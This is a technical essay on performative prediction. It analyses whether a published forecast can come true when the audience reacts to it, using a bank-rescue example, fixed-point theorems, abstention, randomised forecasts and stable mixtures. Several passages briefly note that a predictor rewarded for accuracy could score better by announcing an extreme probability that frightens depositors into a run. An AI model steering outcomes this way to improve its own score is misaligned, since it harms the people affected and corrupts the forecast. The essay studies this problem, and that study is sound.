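Rummens and Cuypers use a version of the paradox in which the prediction becomes known. One system has to write down whether a second system will choose 0 or 1. The second system follows the rule that if the prediction P is revealed, it chooses the opposite. A correct revealed prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P, which is impossible. The rule doesn't specify what the second system chooses when nobody reveals a prediction.

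Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a device of this type with a red and a blue light bulb. A supercomputer must press a red or a blue button at 11:59 to predict which bulb will be lit at noon. A circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the bulb of the other color. If the computer presses neither button, the circuit has nothing to reverse, and its builder must have decided separately what it does then. The supervisor's rule about published probabilities left s open in the same way. Suppose the builder wired the circuit to light the blue bulb by default. The computer can then press neither button and still correctly forecast blue. It could even announce that forecast to everyone in the room, because the circuit responds only to the buttons.

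In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst says the paradox requires that the predictor make a prediction, that someone feed it to the device, and that the device not malfunction. If any of these conditions fails, a perfect predictor and a contrary device can coexist. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise concludes that if someone would defy any prediction of their behaviour, the predictor either is inaccurate or does not share its prediction with them.

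The predictor in Rummens and Cuypers's example cannot abstain. When it finds no solution, it writes 0 by default, and it can then compute that the other system will choose 1. Writing 1 instead would still be wrong, because the other system would then choose 0.

More computing power would not help this predictor. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, explains that the predictor's own prediction is one of the causes of the event, so it would first have to predict what it will predict, and then revise that prediction again and again. An abstention also affects what follows, but the predictor can work out those effects without first settling on a number, and the device's response to an abstention does not have to contradict a forecast.

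Writers disagree about where the paradox comes from. Rummens and Cuypers say it arises because a prediction is a physical event in the world it describes, and they conclude that an observer outside the universe would escape it. Takács and Dorst report that Victor Gijsbers connects it with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Turing's proof uses a program that runs the supposed tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts.

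Abstention has the same effect on either account. A tester that may answer "don't know" can avoid ever being wrong, but the contrary program then needs an instruction for what to do when the tester answers "don't know", and that instruction determines whether the program halts.

### A rescue that requires a published number

Suppose the law allows the supervisor to rescue the bank only after an official forecast has put the probability of failure above 50%. The predictor abstains, but depositors, journalists and the supervisor all work out that the bank has an 80% chance of failing. The supervisor would like to step in but has no power to, so the chance of failure remains 80%.

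Everyone's belief is correct, and this doesn't require anyone to be ignorant or slow. This meets the stricter test, q = s, so abstention restores consistency here. It can do so because the reaction is announcement-driven, meaning that the audience reacts to the public statement rather than to the belief behind it.

The law could instead require a rescue whenever the predictor abstains. Everyone would then expect the bank to fail with probability 0.2, and they would again be right. Consistency requires only that people's beliefs not influence the response to silence too much.

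An abstention can succeed even when the reaction is partly driven by belief. Let λ be the probability that the supervisor finds some legal way to act on her belief without a published forecast. If she believes that failure is more than 50% likely, the bank fails after an abstention with probability 0.8 - 0.6λ. Her belief is correct only if this probability is above 0.5, which requires λ to be less than one half. With λ = 0.25, for example, everyone can correctly expect a 0.65 probability of failure after an abstention, even though publishing a forecast of 0.65 would lead to a certain rescue. If λ is one half or more, no belief she could hold would be correct.

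The exception also depends on who counts as a publisher. A newspaper could print the 0.8 that everyone has inferred. This changes nothing if only the official predictor's forecasts count under the law, but if any prominent forecast counts, the newspaper triggers the rescue and makes its own figure wrong.

A predictor that stays silent can still prove later that it had a forecast. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests putting the prediction in a sealed envelope or sending a cryptographic commitment, an encoded message that nobody can read until the sender releases the key. People could then check, over many banks, whether the hidden forecasts were accurate. This works with a law that responds only to published numbers. If a supervisor acts on what she believes, the envelope protects the forecast only as long as she cannot guess what is in it.

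### Why publication can matter when everyone already knows

Publication can also matter without any such law. It makes a forecast common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the forecast, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. People can all hold the same belief without its being common knowledge, because each may be unsure what the others think.

Suppose the supervisor has no money of her own and needs three large lenders to rescue the bank together. Each will lend only if confident that the other two will. After the predictor abstains, each lender privately works out that the bank will fail with probability 0.8, but none is sure the others have done the same. Nobody lends, and 0.8 is correct. If the predictor had published 0.8, each lender could have been confident that the others had seen it, and the rescue might have gone ahead.

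*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) makes this argument about prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as public probabilities. On this account, scattered private beliefs may have little effect because nobody knows whether others hold them strongly enough to act. A visible price gives everyone the same number to act on. After the June 2024 US presidential debate, for instance, one market's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko suggests that donors, journalists and party figures were then responding to the odds as well as the debate.

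The article does not measure this response. It uses trading data, such as whether a price movement lasted and whether traders agreed, to predict how much influence the movement will have, but it does not test the prediction against what donors or officials did. It also acknowledges earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts on behaviour to be mixed and often overstated. Publication plausibly has an effect of its own, but the article gives little evidence of how large it is.

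Abstention is also public, which creates a further difficulty. If the three lenders together see the predictor abstain, and each knows that the others can do the calculation, then 0.8 may become common knowledge without anyone publishing it. If it does, they lend, the bank fails with probability 0.2, and the regress starts again. So the lenders' belief stays correct under abstention only while they doubt one another's reasoning. A supervisor who legally needs a published number, by contrast, cannot act on 0.8 even if everyone knows it.

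## What continuity of the reaction does and does not provide

In every example so far where no announced number comes true, the audience's reaction has a jump. Continuity rules out jumps, so some continuity condition might guarantee that a predictor that may abstain always has a self-consistent report. It could apply to announced numbers, to silence or to the audience's beliefs.

### Continuity in the announced number

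If f is continuous, the 1954 theorem already supplies a self-consistent number, and the predictor can announce it instead of abstaining.

The theorem does not guarantee that a predictor rewarded for accuracy will announce the fixed point. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only to the true probability, as long as forecasts don't affect events. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) take any such rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, and construct a gentle reaction whose only fixed point is that number but under which a different announcement scores better.

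Suppose that when a predictor announces a probability p that a bank will fail, nervous depositors make it fail with probability f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the predictor announces 1 instead, the bank fails with probability 0.95 and the expected squared error is only 0.05. Adding abstention doesn't solve this problem, because a self-consistent forecast already exists and the predictor has an incentive to announce a different one.

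### Continuity at silence

A reaction is continuous at a report if all reports close enough to it lead to nearly the same result. The enlarged reaction function F is therefore continuous at silence if every report close enough to ⊥ leads to a probability close to s. This always holds because silence is an isolated point, meaning that the only report near it is silence itself, which leads to exactly s. Continuity therefore puts no restriction on s, whether the supervisor responds to silence with a rescue, does nothing, or follows some arbitrary rule, and F is continuous exactly when f is.

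Brouwer's fixed point theorem does not apply to the enlarged set of reports either, because that set is not convex. The theorem covers continuous maps from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself. *Fine-Grained Liquid Democracy for Cumulative Ballots* (2022), which uses the theorem for voters whose ballots depend on one another's, likewise requires each voter's set of possible ballots to be convex. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, but no report lies halfway between 0.5 and silence. The enlarged set is also disconnected, with silence separate from the numbers, so a continuous map from the set into itself need not have a fixed point. For example, a rule that sends every number to silence, and silence to 0.5, is continuous and leaves no report unchanged.

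Any reaction is automatically continuous at an isolated point. If the predictor could announce only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, each of these would be isolated, so even the supervisor's sharp cutoff would count as continuous, but no forecast would be correct. The 1954 argument therefore needs an unbroken range of possible announcements as well as a continuous reaction.

One could connect silence to the numbers by allowing increasingly vague versions of "0.5" that approach silence. Continuity at silence would then restrict s to values close to what the vaguest announcements produce. But silence would still not solve F(r) = r.

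### Continuity in belief

The audience's reaction might instead change gradually with its belief. Let h(q) be the probability that the bank fails if silence leaves the supervisor with belief q, so that s = h(q). If h is continuous, then by the 1954 argument some belief satisfies h(q) = q. Silence that left her with this belief would pass the stricter test, q = s.

If her reaction is belief-driven, however, h is the same function as f, so the predictor could have published q instead of leaving her to infer it. Continuity of h guarantees that a correct belief exists, but not that she will reach it when the predictor abstains.

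The two functions differ if she applies a sharp cutoff to published forecasts but acts gradually on her own estimates. A belief of 0.5 after silence can then be correct even though no published forecast would be correct. The law that allowed a rescue only after a published forecast above 50% had the same effect, and there h was constant at 0.8.

### Can silence fill the gap left by a jump?

On a graph of the original bank's reaction, the curve is at 0.8 for announcements up to 0.5 and at 0.2 for higher ones. A vertical line joining the two pieces would cross the diagonal at 0.5, where a fixed point seems to be missing.

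An abstention can replace this point if the bank then fails with probability exactly 0.5 and the supervisor's belief is also 0.5. She could make the probability 0.5 by tossing a fair coin whenever no forecast appears and rescuing the bank on heads, because the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5. If the coin were slightly biased, so that s was 0.47, her belief would be off by 0.03, much less than the residual of 0.3 for the best published number.

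But she must then treat silence differently from a published 0.5, which leads to no rescue and a failure probability of 0.8. A supervisor whose reaction is belief-driven cannot do this, since both messages leave her believing 0.5. And if she is willing to toss a coin after silence, she could also toss it after a published 0.5. That would make f(0.5) = 0.5, so 0.5 would be a self-consistent forecast and abstention would be unnecessary. Silence is useful here only if something, such as a law about published forecasts, stops her from tossing the coin after a published 0.5.

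Once she treats silence separately, 0.5 is not special, because silence also passes the test q = s if she does nothing and correctly believes 0.8. The value 0.5 matters only if silence is supposed to complete the curve.

### A steep fall instead of a jump

A real supervisor might be less abrupt. Suppose that as the published probability rises from 0.495 to 0.505, her chance of stepping in rises steadily from 0 to 1. Within that range,

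f(p) = 0.5 - 60(p - 0.5),

while f(p) is 0.8 below it and 0.2 above it. The curve no longer has a jump, and 0.5 is self-consistent. But the predictor has to hit 0.5 almost exactly.

| Announced probability of failure | Resulting probability of failure | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0.56 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.501 | 0.44 | 0.061 |
| 0.505 | 0.2 | 0.305 |

An error of 0.001 in the forecast moves the outcome by 0.06. The residual stays below 0.01 only if the announcement is within about 0.00016 of the fixed point.

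The predictor needs to know the supervisor's rule about as precisely as it did with the sharp cutoff. If the fall is really centred on 0.505, an announcement of 0.5 again prompts no rescue, and the bank fails with probability 0.8. Palacio-Vera reports a related result from Rothschild's 1964 model of farm prices, in which the public forecast affects what producers expect. The price settles at its equilibrium if the forecast is perfect and the market is stable, but never reaches it if the forecast is imperfect.

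To find the fixed point, a predictor that can calculate f(p) for any p should repeatedly halve the range, searching higher when the result is above the announcement and lower when it is below. Twelve halvings of the range from 0 to 1 are enough for the precision needed here. Correcting each announcement to its result does not find the fixed point. Starting from 0.501, the predictor would move to 0.44, then alternate between 0.8 and 0.2.

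The calculation is easy if the predictor knows f, but learning f from experience is much harder. After each announcement, the predictor learns only whether one bank failed. It would need a few hundred comparable cases to tell a failure probability of 0.44 from one of 0.5 with any confidence, and the supervisor would have to keep the same rule throughout.

This leaves a practical case for abstaining even though a correct number exists. Suppose the predictor knows the centre of the fall only to within a percentage point. If it announces 0.5, the resulting probability of failure could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If the law forbids a rescue without a published number, abstaining leads to a failure probability of 0.8 wherever the fall is, so the predictor's private forecast can be correct even though it doesn't know the exact threshold.

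Abstaining must not be taken to mean that no number would have come true, though, because some number would have. The predictor can honestly convey only that it does not trust itself to hit that number. Abstaining also does not help if the supervisor reacts to what she believes will happen, because her own estimate then has to be just as precise as a published forecast would have been.

### When a correct list of forecasts is too hard to find

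Halving works because the predictor is looking for one number. If it publishes forecasts for many banks at once, and each forecast affects the other banks' chances, it needs a list of forecasts that are all correct once announced. Let x be the announced list and g(x) the resulting list of probabilities. For a predictor judged by squared error, a performatively stable model is a list for which g(x) = x.

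*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to compute stable models with several parameters. It measures the strength of the feedback by a number ρ, which combines the sensitivity of the data to the model with the shape of the loss function. With squared error, ρ is the largest factor by which the reaction can magnify a change in the announcement, so it is 60 for the bank with the steep fall. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee that retraining converges requires ρ to be below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete.

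Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, describes PPAD as a class of problems for which a particular combinatorial principle guarantees that a solution exists. The best-known is computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is one of the hardest problems in the class. An efficient general method for finding stable models would therefore also find Nash equilibria efficiently, which Anagnostides and colleagues consider unlikely to be possible.

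The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model's parameters. How far ρ must exceed 1 for hard cases to exist depends on the accuracy required. With a tolerance of 0.001 on the measure of stability, there are hard cases with ρ at about 1.07, while a looser tolerance requires stronger feedback. There is an efficient algorithm if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly the fourth power of the tolerance.

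They also prove a limit that does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. If a method can learn about the reaction only by trying a model and seeing which model would be best for the resulting data, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

None of this applies to a single announced probability, for which halving is fast however steep the reaction is. The hardness result also concerns the worst case, so it makes an efficient method for every reaction unlikely, but particular groups of banks might be easy. *Fine-Grained Liquid Democracy for Cumulative Ballots* shows that finding an approximate fixed point takes at most as many trials as the steepness divided by the tolerance, raised to a power that grows with the number of voters. This may be feasible for two or three linked forecasts, but it could be hopeless for several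 hundred. A predictor might then have to abstain because it cannot find a correct list in time, even though one is known to exist.

### Rounding and Aubert's objection

Even for a single bank, the correct number may be one that the predictor is not allowed to publish. Suppose the steep fall in failure probability is centred on a forecast of 0.503, and forecasts may have only two decimals. The bank fails with probability 0.68 if the predictor announces 0.50, and with probability 0.20 if it announces 0.51. The fixed point is about 0.50295, so no permitted forecast is exact. The smallest residual is 0.18, at 0.50.

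Announcing a third decimal would almost solve the problem, since a forecast of 0.503 leads to a failure probability of 0.500. This is simpler than abstaining, but it works only if the supervisor reads the third decimal. If she rounds 0.503 to 0.50 before applying her rule, the bank again fails with probability 0.68.

Karl Egil Aubert, the mathematician who devised the example of the ten-voter town, objected that Simon was not justified in using continuous variables in his proof about election forecasts. He also considered the proof redundant, because experience already showed that public election forecasts could come true. He made a broader complaint in the introduction to a 1984 article, reproduced in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*: the prestige of physics tempts social scientists to imitate its mathematics, and many academics cite deep theorems to impress or silence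 colleagues.

The cosmologist John Barrow made a similar objection in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf replied in his review of the book, "Taking it to the limits" (*Times Higher Education*, 1998), that Simon had only wanted to show that it is logically possible for a published poll to be accurate, and that the assumption of continuity did not affect this. Barrow answered in a letter that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

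Barrow is right about the theorem, but a counting argument gives an approximate version of the result without using it. In a town with n voters, let r(k) be the number of votes a candidate receives after a forecast of k votes. Let k be the largest forecast for which r(k) is at least k. If k is n, the forecast is exact. Otherwise the forecast k is exact or too low, and k + 1 is too high. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the candidate's total by more than m votes, the errors of these two forecasts add up to at most m + 1. The better of them is therefore off by at most (m + 1)/2 votes.

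Suppose five of the ten voters always support the candidate, four never do, and one does only if the forecast gives the candidate five votes or fewer. A forecast of five produces six votes, and a forecast of six produces five, so no forecast is exact, but both are off by one vote. In an electorate of a million, an error of one vote would rarely matter, so approximate consistency is enough for most purposes and Durlauf's defence of Simon works. In the town of ten it may not be enough, because five votes is a tie and six is a win.

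The same counting argument applies to the bank if we treat each hundredth of probability as a vote. Moving the forecast from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the resulting probability by 48 percentage points, so the argument guarantees only that some forecast is within 24.5 points of the result. The best available forecast is off by 18 points.

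## Equilibria obtained by randomising

Even with a sharp cutoff and no option to abstain, the bank case can have an equilibrium if either the supervisor or the predictor randomises. If the supervisor randomises in the right way, a published forecast comes true, but if the predictor does the randomising, its forecasts are right only on average.

### A supervisor who is indifferent at the threshold

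Suppose the supervisor has her cutoff because Parliament judges her by the published forecast p. She gains p - 0.5 in reputation if she rescues the bank and zero if she does nothing. She therefore prefers a rescue when p is above 0.5 and no rescue when it is below. At exactly 0.5 she is equally happy to rescue the bank with any probability.

If she then rescues the bank with probability r, it fails with probability 0.8 - 0.6r, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If she decides by tossing a fair coin, so that r = 1/2, the forecast is right.

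Her preferences don't make her choose r = 1/2, however. With a cutoff of 0.6, she would have to rescue the bank one time in three for a forecast of 0.6 to come true, but she would be equally content with any other frequency. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a separate reason to randomise near a cutoff. When two actions look about equally good, choosing between them at random sacrifices little and helps her learn how much harm each one does. This explains why she might randomise, but not why she would use exactly the probability that the forecast needs.

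### Kakutani's theorem and signalling games

Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends to reactions with a set of possible results. Let Φ(p) be the set of failure probabilities that can follow an announcement of p if the supervisor does what she prefers:

Φ(p) = {0.8} if p < 0.5, Φ(p) = [0.2, 0.8] if p = 0.5, and Φ(p) = {0.2} if p > 0.5.

A fixed point is now a number p that belongs to Φ(p), and 0.5 is one. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the possible announcements form a closed, bounded and convex set, every Φ(p) is non-empty and convex, and the graph of Φ includes all its limit points. Her indifference at 0.5 adds the vertical line missing from the bank's reaction curve. If she always did nothing at 0.5, the graph would lack the point where an announcement of 0.5 leads to 0.2, and the theorem would not apply.

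John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. If two strategies are both best responses to what the other players do, any random choice between them is also a best response. Each player's best responses therefore form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

Nash's result covers finite signalling games. In such a game, chance picks a state, such as whether the bank is weak or sound. A sender sees the state and chooses a message from a finite list, and a receiver sees only the message and chooses an action. The sender's strategy specifies a message for each state, and the receiver's specifies an action after each message, so both have finitely many strategies. The list of messages is still finite if silence is added to it. An equilibrium therefore exists with or without silence, so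 its existence is not a reason to let the predictor abstain.

An equilibrium does not have to contain a correct forecast either. Suppose the predictor may announce any whole percentage and its loss is the squared error, while the supervisor again earns p - 0.5 from a rescue. Announcing 0.5 gives the predictor a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. Announcing 0.49 or 0.51 gives an expected loss of 0.2561, and every other number gives a larger one. The predictor therefore announces 0.5, and the supervisor may rescue the bank with any probability r. Every value of r gives an equilibrium, but the forecast is correct only if r is one half. For example, if the supervisor never rescues the bank after a forecast of 0.5, the bank fails with probability 0.8, yet neither player can gain by changing strategy.

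### A program that contradicts its own forecast

Computer programs that try to predict one another run into the same regress as the supervisor. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids it with an oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about other programs, including those that also query it. A program can query whether another program will output 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p, answers no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it equals p.

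Their example is a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all such questions at once. They also show that players who choose their actions by consulting such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some such oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know which game they are playing.

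For the bank, the predictor would answer only whether the probability of failure is above 50%, and it would randomly answer yes half the time. The supervisor would rescue the bank after a yes. Before the predictor draws its answer, the probability of failure is exactly 0.5, so either answer is acceptable. But the probability is 0.2 after a yes and 0.8 after a no, so anyone who hears the answer should expect the opposite of what it suggests.

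### Random forecasts that are right in the long run

The idea that a forecaster might gain from randomising comes from work on repeated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and similarly for every other probability. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Any forecaster who does not randomise will be poorly calibrated on some sequence of events, but randomising makes it possible to bring the announced probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence.

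This guarantee does not cover the bank. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) explains that it requires the forecaster's opponent to act without knowing the number drawn. An opponent who sees each forecast first can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which keeps the average error at 50 percentage points or more. The supervisor has to see the forecast, since it is addressed to her. The same problem arises in Grunberg and Modigliani's game of matching coins, where tossing your coin protects you only until you have to show it.

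Foster and Hart therefore propose a weaker standard, smooth calibration, which combines nearby forecasts before comparing them with outcomes. Suppose it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast was badly wrong on its own, but it rained on 90 of the 300 days overall, or 30%, so the forecaster is smoothly calibrated. A forecaster can meet this standard against any opponent without randomising, even if the opponent knows each forecast in advance. Against an opponent who always contradicts the forecast, the forecaster can alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%.

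The predictor could alternate between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 for the bank, or for a series of banks like it. Then 80% of the banks given a forecast of 0.5 would fail, as would 20% of those given 0.51. Half would fail overall, which is close to the average forecast of 0.505.

In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart argue that decision makers lose little under the weaker standard because they respond similarly to nearly equal forecasts. But the supervisor rescues the bank at 0.51 and leaves it alone at 0.5. If her response changed gradually, f would be continuous and some number would be self-consistent anyway. Foster and Hart also point out that this kind of calibration involves no actual prediction, because the forecaster chooses each number to offset its past errors. They call this "backcasting".

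### Accurate prediction under any feedback

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses these methods to show that one can always predict social events accurately, however people react. In his sense, a random predictor is accurate if

|E[c(x,p)(y - p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection,

where x stands for the known facts of a case, p for the announced number and y for the outcome. If the only test is the constant 1, the average forecast just has to match the average outcome. Perdomo identifies this with the standard of 1954. For a predictor that always announces the same number, it does amount to f(p) = p, but for one that randomises it is much weaker.

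His predictor first makes n forecasts with an algorithm for repeated forecasting and observes what follows each one. It then picks one of those n rounds at random and forecasts as it did in that round. This works even if the reaction function is unknown and has jumps, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

To show why the predictor must randomise, Perdomo uses an example in which a forecast of p makes the event's probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p - 0.01 otherwise. Any single forecast is therefore wrong by 0.01. If the predictor instead picks 0.5 or a slightly higher number with equal probability, the average forecast equals the average probability of the event. As the gap between the two numbers shrinks to zero, the predictor also gets arbitrarily close to passing every test that varies continuously with p.

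The restriction to continuous tests matters because a discontinuous test, such as checking whether the announced number was exactly 0.5, exposes the error immediately. In the bank example, this test would show that 80% of the banks with a forecast of 0.5 fail. Perdomo refers to all bounded tests in his introduction, but the theorem he proves covers only those that are continuous in the forecast.

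Perdomo stresses a different limitation. In his example, the random predictor has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst that any constant forecast could have. Announcing 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then almost never or almost always happen. The random predictor passes the tests but explains none of the variation in outcomes. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should also steer events, though this brings back the problem of a predictor that improves its score by announcing 1 and frightening depositors into a run.

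### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo extend the result from forecasts of a single event to models that may also change the features of the people they assess. A random choice among forecasts is a stable mixture if no fixed forecast would have done better on average on the outcomes that the random choice brings about. They prove that one can come arbitrarily close to such a mixture for any reaction, continuous or not.

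The proof uses a no-regret algorithm. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed forecast in hindsight, and the algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by T, shrinks to zero. For squared error, with announcements p₁, p₂ and so on and outcomes y₁, y₂ and so on, the argument has three steps:

1. The algorithm keeps its regret R small even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the announcement. An audience that reacts to forecasts is one such opponent.
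2. Each outcome yₜ is a random draw from the probabilities that pₜ brings about. For any fixed forecast c, the observed difference in loss between pₜ and c therefore equals the expected difference plus noise that averages to zero.
3. A predictor that picks one of the T announcements at random therefore has an expected loss at most R/T above that of the best fixed forecast on the same outcomes.

The theorem does not require the reaction to be continuous, but it assumes that losses are bounded and that the algorithm itself does not randomise. Farina and Perdomo also extend the theorem to several predictors with a shared audience, and to audiences that remember earlier forecasts.

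One suitable algorithm announces the average of all past outcomes. In the earlier example, retraining alternated between 0 and 1. If announcing exactly 0.5 leads to an outcome of 1, then the algorithm, starting from 0.5, announces 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on. Every other announcement is 0.5, and the ones in between get closer to 0.5.

The predictor's announcements come to resemble an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.5 + e, where e is small. The expected squared loss of that mixture is 0.25 + e/2 + e²/2. Half of the outcomes are 1, so the best constant forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about e/2 of being stable, yet every forecast the predictor announces is wrong by at least one half.

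For the bank, where the outcomes are less extreme, the excess loss is 0.3e + e²/2:

| e | Excess loss over the best constant forecast | Residual when 0.5 is announced | Residual when 0.5 + e is announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.00305 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 0.301 |

The excess loss almost disappears, but the residuals do not fall below 0.3. Stability compares the mixture only with forecasts that ignore which number the predictor drew. Someone who reads the announcement can do better by expecting failure with probability 0.8 after 0.5 and 0.2 after the higher number, which gives an expected squared loss of 0.16 instead of 0.25. Farina and Perdomo aim to stop the cycle of retraining, and a stable mixture does remove the reason to switch to another fixed model, but the supervisor still can't take the announced number as the probability of failure.

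*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* reports that no-regret learning leads to forecasts at or near fixed points. This result can hold only where fixed points exist. For the bank, forecasts from the same kind of learning settle around the jump.

### How many forecasts the predictor has to try

The no-regret method may need a number of trial models that grows as a power of 1/ε to come within ε of stability. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this number to roughly d log(1/ε) for models with d parameters, and they prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. For a single probability, their method amounts to halving the range until two nearby announcements lie on either side of the jump, then choosing how often to make each. Ten halvings bring the two announcements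 within 0.001 of each other. Each trial still requires many observed outcomes, and for squared error the total number of outcomes grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

The follow-up also gives a shorter proof that nearly stable mixtures exist. It uses a game in which a predictor chooses a mixture, and a critic picks a fixed forecast and gains whatever the mixture loses relative to it. If the critic had to choose first, the predictor could copy the choice and lose nothing. By the minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which the order of moves doesn't matter, the predictor can do almost as well even if it chooses first.

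The word "almost" is necessary because Farina and Perdomo give an example in which every mixture falls slightly short of stability. The bank is another example, since a forecast of 0.5 never prompts a rescue and any higher forecast adds a little to the loss. The proof also requires a convex loss function, meaning that the loss at a point between two forecasts is never higher than the straight line joining their losses. For one non-convex loss, every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4.

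If the feedback is weak enough for Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee (ρ below 1), or exactly at its limit (ρ = 1), the predictor can replace a mixture found by the new method with its mean, a single model that is also nearly stable. This fails for the bank, because the mean of 0.5 and 0.51 is 0.505, a forecast that prompts a rescue.

### Putting a price on silence

A predictor could include abstention in its mixture, but an abstention contains no number and so has no squared loss. We therefore have to assign each abstention a loss, k. Suppose also that the supervisor does nothing after an abstention, so that s = 0.8.

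- If k is at least 0.25, silence is no cheaper than announcing 0.5. The mixture of 0.5 and 0.5 + e remains nearly stable, and the predictor has no use for silence.
- If k is at most 0.16, a predictor that always abstains is stable. The best constant forecast for the resulting outcomes is 0.8, and its expected loss is 0.16.
- If k is between 0.16 and 0.25, no mixture is stable. Every number costs at least 0.25 when announced, so abstaining more often would always be cheaper. But if the predictor always abstains, a constant forecast of 0.8 beats it on the resulting outcomes.

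At k = 0.2, the predictor does best by announcing a number about 13% of the time, but it still misses stability by about 0.006. Without silence it could get arbitrarily close, so adding silence can destroy an approximate equilibrium that randomising over numbers alone provides. This does not contradict Farina and Perdomo's theorems, because their assumptions fail here. The follow-up assumes a convex set of models, but silence is an isolated point, so the set is not convex. The earlier theorem assumes a deterministic no-regret algorithm, and the bank example shows that none exists when silence carries such a penalty.

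No single penalty for abstaining works for every bank. At the original bank, always abstaining is stable only if the penalty is 0.16 or less. But at the second bank, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the correct forecast is 0.6 and has an expected squared loss of 0.24, so abstaining would beat it at any penalty below 0.24.

The penalty for abstaining could instead depend on the case. If the predictor seals its private forecast when it abstains, an examiner can score that forecast after the outcome. Abstaining on the original bank would then carry an expected penalty of 0.16, the expected loss of a sealed forecast of 0.8, and would be stable. Announcing 0.6 for the second bank would also remain stable, because no sealed forecast would score better on the same outcomes.

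## Pooling: when one silence covers many different cases

The examples so far have mostly involved one bank at a time and a supervisor whose rule the audience could know. A predictor that answers questions about many banks will probably abstain on several of them, and the public may be unable to tell those banks apart. The predictor is then pooling, or giving the same output in different cases, and the public can respond only to the average of those cases. That average can come true even if no single bank has a correct number.

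### Supervisors with different thresholds

Suppose there are many banks, each with its own supervisor. As before, a bank fails with probability 0.2 after a rescue and 0.8 without one. Each supervisor must rescue her bank if the public's estimate of its chance of failure, b, is above her threshold, and not otherwise. A survey of depositors measures b. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The predictor knows every threshold, but the public knows only the range. Since all the thresholds lie between 0.2 and 0.8, no bank has a self-consistent forecast, so the predictor abstains on every bank.

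The silent cases look alike to the public, so it has the same estimate b for each. If b is between 0.3 and 0.7, a share (b - 0.3)/0.4 of the supervisors step in, and the average probability of failure is

0.8 - 0.6 × (b - 0.3)/0.4 = 1.25 - 1.5b.

This equals b only at b = 0.5. Half of the supervisors then have a threshold below b and rescue their banks, which still fail with probability 0.2. The others do nothing, and their banks fail with probability 0.8. Overall, half of the banks fail, as the public expected.

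The public's belief is still off by 0.3 for each bank, so the example does not contradict the earlier argument that a correct belief about one bank must be a fixed point. Under silence, q meets only the weaker condition of equaling the average of s over all the silent cases.

The random forecasts in the previous section were also right only on average, but anyone who read the announced number could improve on it. Here the public sees the same silence every time, so 0.5 is the best estimate it can make. That estimate is still less accurate than the predictor's private forecasts, with an expected squared error of 0.25 compared with 0.16.

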